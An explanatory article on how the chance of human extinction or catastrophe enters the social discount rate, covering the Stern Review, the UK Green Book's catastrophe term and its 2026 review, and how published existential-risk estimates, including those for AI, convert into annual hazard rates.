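# Extinction and catastrophe risk in the social discount rate

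## Why would a chance of extinction justify giving the future less weight?

The social discount rate is the annual rate at which a government or planner reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. Treasuries use one when they appraise projects that cost money now and bring benefits later, such as a railway, a flood barrier or a cut in carbon emissions. The long argument over how high the rate should be is partly a moral one about whether a person's welfare counts for less because that person lives later. Many utilitarians have said it doesn't, but they accept giving future welfare less weight because humanity might go extinct, leaving nobody to benefit. On this view, the chance of extinction is a proper ground for discounting welfare itself, and perhaps the only one. The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1% a year for this risk, and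 the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, adds 1% a year for catastrophic and systemic risk.

### Present value and the Ramsey rule

The present value of a future benefit is the amount today that a planner regards as equally good. At a constant rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B·e^(−rt). Because r is in the exponent, small differences in the rate produce large differences in present value over a century. Stern and the American economist William Nordhaus disagree about how much to spend on climate policy, and Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, attributes almost all of that disagreement to their discount rates, 1.4% and 5% respectively. A benefit of £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £247,000 today at Stern's rate and about £6,700 at Nordhaus's.

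Many of these rates come from the Ramsey rule, which goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose a planner gives up a little consumption now so that people at time t can have a little more. What an extra pound adds to welfare is its marginal utility, u′(c), which falls as people get richer. Suppose also that the planner gives welfare at time t a weight of e^(−δt), where δ is the rate of pure time preference: giving welfare less weight only because it comes later. A pound at time t is then worth e^(−δt)·u′(c_t)/u′(c_0) pounds today. The usual assumption is that marginal utility falls by about μ% when consumption rises by 1%. If consumption per person grows at rate g, the ratio of marginal utilities is e^(−μgt), and the discount rate on consumption comes out as

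r = δ + μg.

(Stern, Greaves and many others write η for μ.)

The two terms are morally unrelated. The extinction argument concerns only the weight on welfare, while μg allows for people growing richer. With μ = 1 and g = 2%, people a century from now are about seven times as rich as people today, and an extra pound does them about a seventh as much good. This calculation gives everyone's welfare equal weight, and the same term would lower the discount rate if people were going to be poorer. Ramsey (1928) warned readers in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* not to confuse the rate for future utilities with the rate for future sums of money.

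### The argument and where it came from

Set out by premises, it runs:

1. A given amount of welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.
2. Welfare occurs at a given time only if someone exists then.
3. A planner should maximise expected total welfare.
4. So the planner should weight welfare at time t by the probability that society exists at t.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907) that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of that person's happiness "from a universal point of view". He concluded that posterity matters as much as our contemporaries do, except for two kinds of uncertainty. The effects of our actions on posterity are more uncertain, and because humanity might go extinct, so is "even the existence of human beings to be affected".

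Later writers in the tradition were harsher about impatience and said less about survival. Arthur Pigou, another Cambridge economist, attributed the preference for the present to a "telescopic faculty" that is "defective" (quoted in Freeman and Groom, 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*). HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* traces this view to Pigou's 1920 book and describes the preference as a personal weakness that nobody should bring into a normative exercise. Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" but made no exception for extinction, because he assumed a community that "goes on for ever". He did name wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor he had left out, but he was worried that they would destroy accumulated capital and could push the return on saving below zero, not that they would leave nobody to enjoy it.

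Stern made the exception explicit in an annex to the review's second chapter. *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting* (Mintz-Woo 2021) describes Stern as keeping the rate on welfare above zero because of the chance of human extinction from outside causes, not because future outcomes weigh less. Stern writes this extinction hazard as δ, the letter other economists use for pure time preference, which has caused much confusion.

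Premise 1 is the argument's main moral claim. Greaves illustrates the intuition behind it with a headache. If the sufferer's psychology, circumstances and deserts are the same, the value of curing the headache cannot depend on what year it is. She also gives two arguments against pure time preference. First, suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, would fare slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. Pure time preference can rank the world in which she fares better as worse. Second, if discounting applies to the past as well as the future, past deaths were worse than present ones, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people can foresee that they will later regret today's choices without having learnt anything new.

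Giving the future less weight because of the chance of extinction avoids these problems. We know that the people of the past existed, so their deaths keep full weight. An evaluator who finds in fifty years that society has survived may revise the weights in light of that new information. In Sarah's case, the weight reflects only the chance that her later life never happens.

Premise 2 concerns the survival of society, not of any individual. Freeman and Groom imagine two societies with the same welfare at every date. In one, each person dies at 65 and a newborn takes their place; in the other, this happens at 70. A discount rate based on individual survival would give the future less weight in the first society, even though future welfare is the same in both.

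Premise 3 might seem to bring in a view about how bad it would be for nobody to exist. For ordinary projects it doesn't. If a new hospital leaves the chance of extinction unchanged, the futures in which society has ended are the same with the hospital and without it, so whatever value a planner puts on them drops out of the comparison. (It stops dropping out when a policy changes the risk.)

### From a hazard to a discount factor

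Let h be the extinction hazard, the chance per year that society ceases to exist, given that it has survived so far. Suppose h is constant and extinction follows a Poisson process, so that in any short interval dt it strikes with probability h·dt regardless of what came before. Let S(t) be the probability that society still exists at time t. To exist at t + dt, society must reach t and then get through the interval:

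S(t + dt) = S(t)·(1 − h·dt).

Subtracting S(t) and dividing by dt gives dS/dt = −h·S(t). Society exists today, so S(0) = 1, and the solution is

S(t) = e^(−ht).

Now write w(t) for society's total welfare at time t if it still exists then. After extinction there is no more welfare to add up, so each moment's welfare enters the expected total multiplied by the chance that society gets that far:

E[W] = ∫ S(t)·w(t) dt = ∫ e^(−ht)·w(t) dt.

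A planner who ignored extinction but discounted welfare at a pure rate δ would maximise ∫ e^(−δt)·w(t) dt, which is the same expression with δ in place of h. Freeman and Groom credit this equivalence to the economist Menahem Yaari, whose 1965 paper dealt with a consumer unsure how long he would live. An argument from fairness also leads to this expression. John Harsanyi asked what a rational person would choose without knowing which generation they would join, treating each as equally likely. According to *Discounting climate change* (Dasgupta, 2008), Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal used Yaari's argument in 1979 to show that such a person, in a society with a constant hazard of extinction, would adopt the same discounted sum.

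With h = 0.5% a year, S(100) = e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Welfare a century away gets about three-fifths of the weight of welfare today, and the chance of extinction within the century is about 39%. To go the other way, from a survival probability over T years to an annual hazard, take logarithms:

h = −ln S(T)/T.

A 0.61 probability of surviving 100 years implies a constant annual extinction risk of about 0.5%. Dividing the 39% probability of extinction by 100 would give 0.39%, which is too low because each year's risk applies only to the probability of having survived until then.

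The hazard is added to the Ramsey rule as a separate term, h, so that r = δ + h + μg. Someone who discounts welfare only because of the risk of extinction sets δ to zero. All this assumes that the hazard is constant and that the project does not affect it. Hazards that change over time, or that policy can reduce, need more careful treatment.

### Is this a preference about time?

Discounting for extinction risk uses the same algebra as discounting for time itself, but the justification is different. Derek Parfit, in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and again with the economist Tyler Cowen in 1992, argued that we should discount for improbability and not for time. On this view, remote benefits should often count for less because they are less likely to arrive, and their date is only correlated with that lower probability. Freeman and Groom likewise describe the extinction hazard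 as "a probability of existence" and not a judgement about how much later welfare matters.

If a planner became certain that humanity would last another thousand years, the hazard h would fall to zero for that period, but a planner with a true preference for earlier welfare would go on discounting exactly as before. So h is a forecast, which evidence can show to be wrong, whereas δ is an ethical choice. Mintz-Woo argues, against some philosophers, that weighting for uncertainty is real discounting, since discounting just means weighting things differently. That is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't affect Parfit's distinction.

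### Is extinction the only reason?

Experts disagree about δ. Freeman and Groom report that a 2018 survey of economists by Moritz Drupp and colleagues found a median recommended δ of 0.5%, a mean of about 1.1% and a most common answer of zero. A later survey of philosophers found a median of zero. These figures don't clearly measure support for the extinction-only view, because some respondents may well have included extinction risk in δ, as Stern did.

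Mintz-Woo accepts this reasoning but argues that it applies more widely, because extinction is only one of the outside events that can stop an action from having its intended result. For example, a dam may silt up, or a new technology may make a railway useless. The same logic should then yield a rate higher than the extinction hazard alone, and Sidgwick's remark about uncertain effects also suggests this. This seems right in principle, but these failures differ from project to project, and an appraiser can include them directly in the expected benefits of the dam or the railway. One expert whom Freeman and Groom surveyed wanted risk handled this way, "through the quantity of costs and benefits". Extinction, by contrast, would cut off every project's benefits at once, so a common rate is at least a candidate for handling it.

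The other challenges are defences of pure time preference proper.

Nordhaus infers δ from observed returns. If capital earns 5% a year, growth is 2% and μ is 2, the Ramsey rule implies that δ is 1%. He presents this as description, like a marine biologist studying what sea creatures eat without judging whether it is fair. The trouble is that δ is a residual, so it depends on the chosen μ. With the same return and growth but a μ of 1.5, δ doubles to 2%. Freeman and Groom add that this residual cannot separate impatience from mistakes about growth, risk or taxes, and that market prices may give little weight to the interests of unborn people. They also cite Frikk Nesje's 2024 model, in which people care about the next generation as a whole as well as their own heirs. Private saving then understates their concern for the next generation, and an extra 10–20% of that concern cuts the efficient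 discount rate by roughly 20–40%. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, likewise blamed errors over discounting partly on "overlooking problems with market information".

Greaves points out that market returns matter for judging whether a project is better than other investments, whereas the Ramsey rule matters for judging whether it is better than consuming the money now. A project can be better than one of these alternatives but not the other.

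Kenneth Arrow objects that giving future welfare full weight demands too much sacrifice from the present generation. If investment is productive, that generation should save over two-thirds of its income, according to a calculation of Arrow's that Greaves reports. Ramsey had anticipated this problem. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, and he admitted that the rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. The objection is forceful because the savings would benefit people who will be richer anyway.

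A small extinction hazard does little to lower the optimal saving rate. In the simplest model, where all income comes from capital with a constant return r, the best share of income to save is (1 − d/r)/μ, where d is the total discount rate on welfare, δ plus h. With μ = 1.5 and d = 0, that share is two-thirds. At a 5% return, a hazard of 0.5% lowers it only to 60%, whereas raising μ to 3 without discounting welfare lowers it to a third. Greaves attributes to Dasgupta and others the reply that the implausible saving rate is a sign that μ is too low, not that δ should be positive. Raising μ also seems the better remedy, since it favours the present only to the extent that later people are richer, while a positive δ also counts against later people who turn out poor. The philosopher Paul Kelleher would instead keep δ at zero and deal with unfair burdens on the present in a separate decision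 process. Freeman and Groom worry that governments may not run such a process reliably, in which case a modest δ could serve as a rough safeguard.

Tjalling Koopmans's argument, which often appears alongside Arrow's, concerns logic rather than sacrifice. With an infinite future, undiscounted welfare can add up to infinity on every path, so the totals can't be used to rank the paths. Koopmans showed in 1960 that any ranking of infinite welfare streams that meets certain conditions must show impatience. As Dasgupta explains, the conditions include continuity and a rule that one stream is better than another if it is never lower and sometimes higher. Some economists reply by giving up continuity. Dasgupta's more practical answer, which Greaves endorses, is that an arbitrarily small positive rate is enough. Greaves suggests 10^(−100)% a year as a rate that would be consistent with the theorems.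 For anyone who already accepts a constant extinction hazard h, the survival weights solve the problem without any preference for earlier welfare. If welfare at each date has an upper limit, they keep the expected total finite, at no more than that limit divided by h.

A chance of extinction also addresses a puzzle that Freeman and Groom raise against δ = 0. In a static economy without risk, a planner with no time preference would be indifferent between a hospital today and the same hospital in 140 years, which seems odd. Discounting at 0.5% a year makes one hospital now worth about two then. An extinction hazard of 0.5% a year would give the same result, because there might be nobody left to use the later hospital.

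Arrow's remaining argument is that morality permits some partiality. People may favour their own children over strangers, so perhaps a generation may favour itself. Greaves reports that Cowen and Parfit, among others, reply that one can hold that future welfare is just as valuable and still deny that anyone has a duty to maximise total value. On this view, the permission to favour oneself belongs in an account of what we owe, not in the measure of value. A defender can answer that the planner's formula was only ever meant to guide action. But Dasgupta doubts that a permission for private individuals extends to public officials. Arrow's proposal also fails to justify a constant positive δ, because he would have each generation give extra weight to itself and equal weight to all later ones, while a constant positive δ gives people in 2300 less weight than people in 2200.

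## Where do the Stern Review's 0.1% and the Green Book's 1% come from?

If the risk of extinction is the only reason to give future welfare less weight, the size of that risk determines how much less it gets. The Stern Review used 0.1% a year, while the Treasury has included 1% in the Green Book rate since 2003 as its catastrophe-risk term, L. Neither figure came from a study of how likely extinction is. Stern assumed 0.1%, and most of the evidence behind the Treasury's 1% was about the deaths of individuals.

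### Stern's 0.1%

Stern needed a value for the extinction hazard (his δ) because the review's damage estimates add up welfare over centuries. He chose a small one based on a judgement, not a measurement, that the probability of extinction "appears to be low". In a postscript to the review, he translated several rates into chances of survival. Humanity has a 91% chance of lasting another century if the hazard is 0.1% a year, and a 37% chance if it is 1%.

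The table is most useful as an argument against higher rates. An economist who discounts welfare at 1% a year solely because of extinction risk must believe that humanity will probably be extinct within a hundred years. Stern conceded that even 0.1% looked high, since humanity's survival to date would be remarkable under such a risk. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200), or about one in 10^87. The figure therefore makes sense only as a guess about the present and future, when people can destroy themselves in ways their ancestors couldn't.

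The later climate damage comes, the more its estimated size depends on the hazard rate h. The Stern Review expressed the damage as the permanent percentage cut in consumption, starting now, that would be equally bad. It also set μ at 1, which means that losing 10% of consumption reduces a rich generation's welfare as much as a poor one's. The weight on a given percentage loss therefore depends only on the probability of surviving until it happens. Suppose, as a simplified case, that climate change does no damage for a hundred years and then reduces consumption by 10% forever. The years after the first century carry a share e^(−100h) of the total weight, which is 91% with a hazard of 0.1% and 37% with a hazard of 1%. The equivalent permanent cuts are about 9.1% and 3.8%.

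The 0.1% figure can fairly be called arbitrary, since the judgement that extinction is improbable would fit 0.05% or 0.2% just as well. But the choice within that range makes little difference, because the equivalent cut in the stylised case moves only between about 9.5% and 8.3%. The damage estimates depend much more on whether the hazard is nearer 0.1% or 1%. Stern's argument for the lower figure is fairly strong, because a 1% hazard implies a 63% chance of extinction within a century, which is a very pessimistic forecast.

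### What L has meant

The Treasury derived its 1% differently. Until the early 2000s it used a discount rate of 6%, based on what money could earn if the government left it in the private sector. HM Treasury dates the change to 2003, when the Green Book adopted a rate of 3.5% built from the Ramsey rule. L accounted for one percentage point of that rate.

In 2003 the Treasury described L as the chance of an event so devastating that it would wipe out, or at least radically alter, the returns on public projects. Its examples included major wars, natural disasters, and new technology that makes a project obsolete early. Obsolescence is very different from the other two, because if a new kind of train makes a railway worthless, the people who would have used the railway are still there and probably better off.

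By February 2026 the Treasury had changed the definition of L but kept its value at 1%. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the Green Book supplement that sets out the rate, defines L as an allowance for "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal". Its example is now natural disasters unconnected with the project. L also includes "a small premium for systemic risk", because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with people's incomes. Yet the same document describes 1.0% as the value for "the probability of catastrophic risk". That figure can't be only a probability if it includes a premium, and the Treasury did not publish how much of it is for each.

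Two other passages of the guidance show how far L had moved from measuring the risk of human extinction. On overseas aid, HM Treasury warned officials that the standard rate might not suit projects, partly because the probability of catastrophe differs between countries. That is true of earthquakes or civil war, but human extinction would affect every country. For health effects, the Treasury removed the growth allowance μg from the rate, because an extra year of life is worth no less to someone richer. This left 1.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for L. At that rate, a year of healthy life gained thirty years from now counted for 64% of one gained today, compared with 86% without L.

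### Death rates are not extinction hazards

Four sources supplied estimates for L, but only one, from the economist David Newbery, concerned the risk of the end of humanity. To support an L of 1%, his figure has to mean 1% a year, equivalent to the 63% chance of extinction within a century that Stern's table makes look implausible. A 1% chance over a whole century would imply a hazard of only about 0.01% a year, a hundredth of L.

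The other three estimates, by Erhun Kula, by David Pearce and David Ulph, and by the consultancy OXERA, are based on the rate at which individual people die. OXERA's *A Social Time Preference Rate for Use in Long-Term Discounting* (2002), a report for three government departments, discusses L under the heading "Changing life chances". About one in a hundred people in the UK dies each year, so this method gives a figure close to 1%.

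An individual's chance of dying is a good reason for that individual to discount the future, as Yaari's consumer did, but not for a society that replaces its dead. Freeman and Groom imagined two societies, with lifespans of 65 and 70 years. If each has equal numbers of people at every age, their annual death rates are 1/65 (1.54%) and 1/70 (1.43%). A planner who mistakenly used these as hazard rates would give welfare a century away 21% of full weight in the first society and 24% in the second, when both weights should be 100%.

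The method also implies, oddly, that if doctors extended everyone's life by five years, the planner would have to place a higher value on flood barriers whose benefits come long after everyone now alive has died. Individual mortality does matter for some projects, such as hip replacements, because a patient may die before getting the full benefit. An appraiser can allow for that when estimating the benefits of the operation.

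### Dropping δ but keeping L

The Treasury adopted part of Stern's position. For projects with effects beyond 50 years, HM Treasury required officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference, citing Stern's conclusion that applying pure time preference to large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present was not ethically defensible. This lowered the starting rate from 3.5% to 3%, made up of 2% for growth and 1% for L. Although the test was designed to follow Stern on the ethics of discounting, it kept a catastrophe term ten times as large as Stern's extinction hazard.

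Both the standard rate and the reduced rate fall in steps after year 30. A benefit of £1 million in year 100 is worth about £51,000 today on the standard schedule and about £77,000 on the reduced one. If the Treasury had also replaced its 1% for L with Stern's 0.1%, and let the rate fall in the same proportions, the benefit would have been worth about £166,000. L therefore reduced the value of distant benefits more than pure time preference did, although the test was meant to expose the effect of pure time preference.

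OXERA recommended that the discount rate fall in steps, from 3.5% to 1% after year 300, because future interest rates are uncertain, not because the hazard declines over time. It based the steps on a model that Richard Newell and William Pizer had fitted to American data, and took the 3.5% starting point from the Treasury's draft. The later reduced rates are the 3% scaled down in proportion to OXERA's steps. If L falls in the same proportion, it still implies only a 42% chance of surviving the first century, and after year 300 it is still nearly 0.3% a year, about three times Stern's figure.

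### The 2026 review

In December 2025 the Treasury asked Freeman and Groom to review the discount rate, including whether L still accounted correctly for "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk. In their report the following June, they found that L was assumed to contain existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities". They recommended leaving individual mortality out of the discount rate and putting obsolescence into the estimates of a project's benefits. They would still keep L at 1%, "although with a very different conceptual justification". L would become a risk premium, an addition to the discount rate for projects whose benefits rise and fall with the economy.

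A risk premium accounts for how a project's benefits vary with people's wealth, and it would apply even if there were no risk of extinction. Suppose that in thirty years people will be either twice as rich as now or exactly as rich, with equal probability, and that μ is 1, so that an extra pound does half as much good in the rich case. A project that pays £100 in both cases is worth £75 in today's terms. A railway that pays £150 if people are rich, because they travel more, and £50 if they are not, has the same average payment but is worth only £62.50, because most of its benefit comes when people need it least. Over thirty years, losing a sixth of the value in this way is equivalent to adding about 0.6% a year to the discount rate.

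An older argument, the Arrow–Lind theorem, held that a government has so many projects that it can ignore the risk of each. Freeman and Groom think recent evidence makes this hard to support. Their own estimates of the right premium vary a good deal, though:

- The standard model based on consumption gives a very low figure. Allowing for rare economic disasters raises it to 0.3–0.5%, and they think 0.5% is justifiable once all sources of risk are included.
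- Responses to their survey suggest something closer to 1%.
- Guidance in other countries with similar frameworks generally lies between 0% and 2%.
- Financial markets point to 1.9%. Shares earn about 5% a year more than safe assets, but the average public project is less than half as sensitive to the economy as shares are, and the government faces fewer taxes and other frictions than private investors.

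They settled on 1% "after balancing all this evidence". That is a reasonable compromise between 0.5% and 1.9%, but the evidence would also have allowed 0.75% or 1.25%. By coincidence, 1% is also the figure the Treasury had used for 23 years on other grounds.

The new justification also changes which projects L should apply to. Extinction would end the benefits of every project, but a risk premium should in principle be zero for a project whose benefits are the same in good times and bad, and higher for one that depends heavily on a growing economy. Many of the experts whom Freeman and Groom consulted wanted premiums set project by project. The review recommends a uniform 1% in most cases because good British evidence on individual projects is lacking, but it makes an exception for projects, such as pandemic protection, that are most valuable when society is in trouble.

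The rest of their rate comes from the Ramsey rule with new values. They add 0.5% for pure time preference and 1.875% for growth (μ of 1.25 times g of 1.5%), then subtract 0.5% for rare economic disasters that people survive. They round the result, 1.875%, up to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields and other evidence. Adding the 1% premium gives 3%.

| Component | Stern Review | Green Book, February 2026 | Freeman and Groom, June 2026 |
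|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Extinction or catastrophe | 0.1% (Stern's δ) | 1.0% (L, including some risk premium) | no separate term |
| Growth (μg) | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.875% |
| Rare economic disasters | no adjustment | no adjustment | −0.5% |
| Risk premium | none | part of L | 1.0% (the new L) |
| Total | 1.4% | 3.5% | 3%, after rounding |

Under this scheme, extinction no longer has a term of its own. Someone persuaded by Sidgwick's argument could object that the formula should include the hazard however small it is, but adding Stern's 0.1% would change the rate less than rounding 1.875% up to 2% does. The review also recommends abolishing the test that the Treasury had taken from Stern, which leaves out pure time preference. Instead, officials would publish the undiscounted benefits of intergenerational projects year by year, so that people could discuss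 fairness separately. For effects more than 125 years away, officials would analyse welfare directly.

The Treasury published its 19-page response to the discount rate review on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). It revised the guidance the same day, citing "changes to the approach to discounting" in the update log for HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013). The headline rate is now 3%, which the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years, according to the University of York's *Treasury updates 25-year-old investment rule following University of York review* (2026). The new rate matches Freeman and Groom's total, but that alone does not establish that the Treasury has adopted their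 reason for the 1% within it.

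## What discount rates do estimates of existential risk imply?

Since 2003, scientists, philosophers and forecasters have published risk estimates of a kind that Stern and the Treasury did not use. The formula h = −ln S(T)/T converts any estimate with a time horizon into an annual rate. For all risks together, the results run from about 0.01% to 0.7% a year. Stern's 0.1% is inside that range and the Treasury's 1% is above it. But the two best-known estimates, by Martin Rees and Toby Ord, give some of the highest rates and cover more than extinction.

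### How people arrived at the numbers

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Freeman and Groom convert these odds to a risk of about 0.7% a year. Rees's estimate was a personal judgement about many dangers combined.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe is extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. His separate estimates for individual dangers included 1 in 10 for artificial intelligence (AI), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He said the figures were meant to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, sees some guesswork in them and reports criticism that the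 pandemic figure is too high. He also notes that Ord's total is close to the 19% chance of extinction before 2100 that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom obtained from a survey of experts in 2008. This agreement is weak corroboration because both figures rest mostly on subjective judgements about technologies that don't exist yet.

Natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are easier to estimate because humanity has a long record of surviving them. Ord puts them at 1 in 10,000 per century. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) used the survival of the genus *Homo* to argue that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. With a much higher hazard, our lineage would probably have died out long ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Seth Baum's caution that early humans did not depend on the fragile systems that support modern civilisation.

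The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and had them argue in teams over four stages. The institute defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. The median expert gave it a 6% chance by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, the institute rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

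A later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about three of the five percentage points.

Two surveys about AI can't be converted into an annual discount rate because they asked about the risk without setting a date. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A 5% risk is about 0.1% a year if spread over 50 years, and about 0.005% a year if spread over 1,000. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the question from an audience at Harvard, with a median in the 40–60% range. That audience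 had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so its answers are weak evidence of general opinion.

For estimates that run to 2100, the conversion in the table starts from the year each was made, except that Rees's is treated as covering a full century.

| Source | Date | Horizon | What was estimated | Probability | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees | 2003 | This century | Civilisation suffers a serious setback | 50% | 0.69% |
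| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | 2008 | To 2100 | Human extinction | 19% | 0.23% |
| Ord, all risks | 2020 | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 | 0.18% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 6% | 0.079% |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | To 2100 | Extinction or near-extinction | 5% | 0.069% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 1% | 0.013% |
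| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 2019 | One year | Extinction from natural causes | Below 1 in 870,000 | Below 0.00012% |
| Ord, natural risks | 2020 | 100 years | Existential catastrophe from natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | None given | Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI | 5% | None |
| Harvard audience | 2026 | None given | Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI | 40–60% | None |

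### How far the estimators disagree

Rees's rate is more than fifty times the superforecasters'. Welfare a century from now gets half of full weight at his rate and about 99% at theirs. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng is closer to the superforecasters than to Rees. He thinks Stern's rate of 0.1% is at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*.

The gaps are wider for particular dangers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, compares Ord's estimates with the superforecasters': 10% against 0.38% for AI, and 3.3% against 0.01% for engineered pandemics, a factor of more than three hundred. Differences in definitions and Ord's later end date of 2120 explain part of the gap, but can hardly explain all of it. Individual forecasts also vary widely around the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts individual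 tournament forecasts to annual rates, and even excluding people who answered zero, the fifth percentile for extinction by AI is about 1 in 80 million a year.

These differences narrowed little during the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute paid participants for being persuasive, but it reports that few changed their minds. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their record so far doesn't show whose risk estimates are more reliable. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower extinction risks, but Hadshar warns that superforecasters are a small group who may simply know each other's views.

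People may also struggle to express very small probabilities. In a public survey accompanying the tournament, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, discussing this with readers of the announcement, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could change the implied discount rate by a factor of ten.

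The tournament's figures are also four years old, and its participants might well give higher ones today. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the answers depended on how soon participants expected advanced AI to arrive. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked them to suppose that cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who replied put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%, whereas their tournament forecasts for extinction by AI had a median of 0.225%. For experts, the figures were 6% and 2%.

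### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Ord's 1 in 6 includes outcomes in which people still exist. His *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* defines existential risks as those of "irrevocably destroying humanity's longterm potential", and includes a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. A permanent dystopia would also count. In either case a vaccine or a clean river would still benefit the people alive, perhaps billions of them. Rees's estimate is even less a measure of extinction risk, because it includes serious setbacks after which civilisation could rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived.

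So 0.18% and 0.7% overstate the extinction hazard that Ord's and Rees's judgements imply. The size of the overstatement depends on how much of each probability is extinction. If extinction made up half of Ord's 1 in 6, for example, the hazard would be 0.087% a year, slightly below Stern's figure.

The tournament also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts put the chance of one by 2100 at 20%, against 6% for extinction, and superforecasters put it at 9%, against 1%. Treating the superforecasters' catastrophe figure as an extinction probability would give a hazard of 0.12% a year, about nine times too high. This kind of mistake is easy to make. *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, describes Ord's 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as the probability of human extinction by 2100. The newest expert panel, in the Forecasting Research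 Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, again uses the threshold of 10% of the world's population, so its answers are not extinction hazards.

### One century's risk is not a permanent rate

Even if Ord's 1 in 6 were all extinction risk, it would cover only the next hundred years, and its implications for later welfare would depend on what happens to the risk after that. The effective discount rate is a convenient measure here. It is the constant annual rate that would give welfare at a chosen date a weight equal to the probability of surviving until then. The conversion formula gives this rate too.

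If the risk is 1 in 6 in every century, the hazard rate h stays at 0.18% a year, and so does the effective discount rate. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. Because the hazard is constant, the expected length of the future is 1/h, or about 550 years.

Now suppose that the risk falls after the first century to Ord's natural level of 1 in 10,000 per century. The chance of lasting 1,000 years becomes

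S(1,000) = (5/6) × (0.9999)^9 ≈ 0.833,

and the effective rate over that period is about 0.018%, a tenth of the constant-hazard figure. Almost all of the discounting happens in the first hundred years. After that, welfare in year 1,000 gets practically the same weight as welfare in year 200. The expected future is now over 800,000 years, because there is a five-in-six chance of reaching a period in which society lasts a million years on average. Both cases begin with exactly the same risk this century.

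It is a lot to assume either that the hazard will fall all the way to the natural level or that it will stay at one in six per century for thousands of years. The fall requires people to bring every man-made risk close to zero and keep it there, including risks from future inventions. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that continued growth will probably make the world richer and better able to pay for its own safety. But he thinks that technologies nobody has yet developed are plausibly the greatest direct risk of extinction, which is a reason to doubt that the danger will pass with this century.

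The hazard may change within a century as well. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction was 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. These figures imply a hazard of about 0.001% a year before 2030 and about 0.014% a year after that. The average over the whole period, 0.013% a year, works for a benefit in 2100 but is about ten times too high for a benefit in 2030, though the difference is tiny at these rates.

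### When the hazard is uncertain

Given how much the estimators disagree, a planner should not be confident of any one hazard. It is tempting to average the candidates and discount at the result, but this gives the distant future too little weight. Suppose there are even odds that the true hazard is 1% a year or 0.01% a year. The average is 0.505%. The chance of survival, however, is the average of the two survival probabilities:

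S(T) = ½e^(−0.01T) + ½e^(−0.0001T).

Over 100 years the discount factor is 0.68, which gives an effective rate of 0.39% a year. Over 1,000 years it is 0.45, and the effective rate falls to 0.08% a year.

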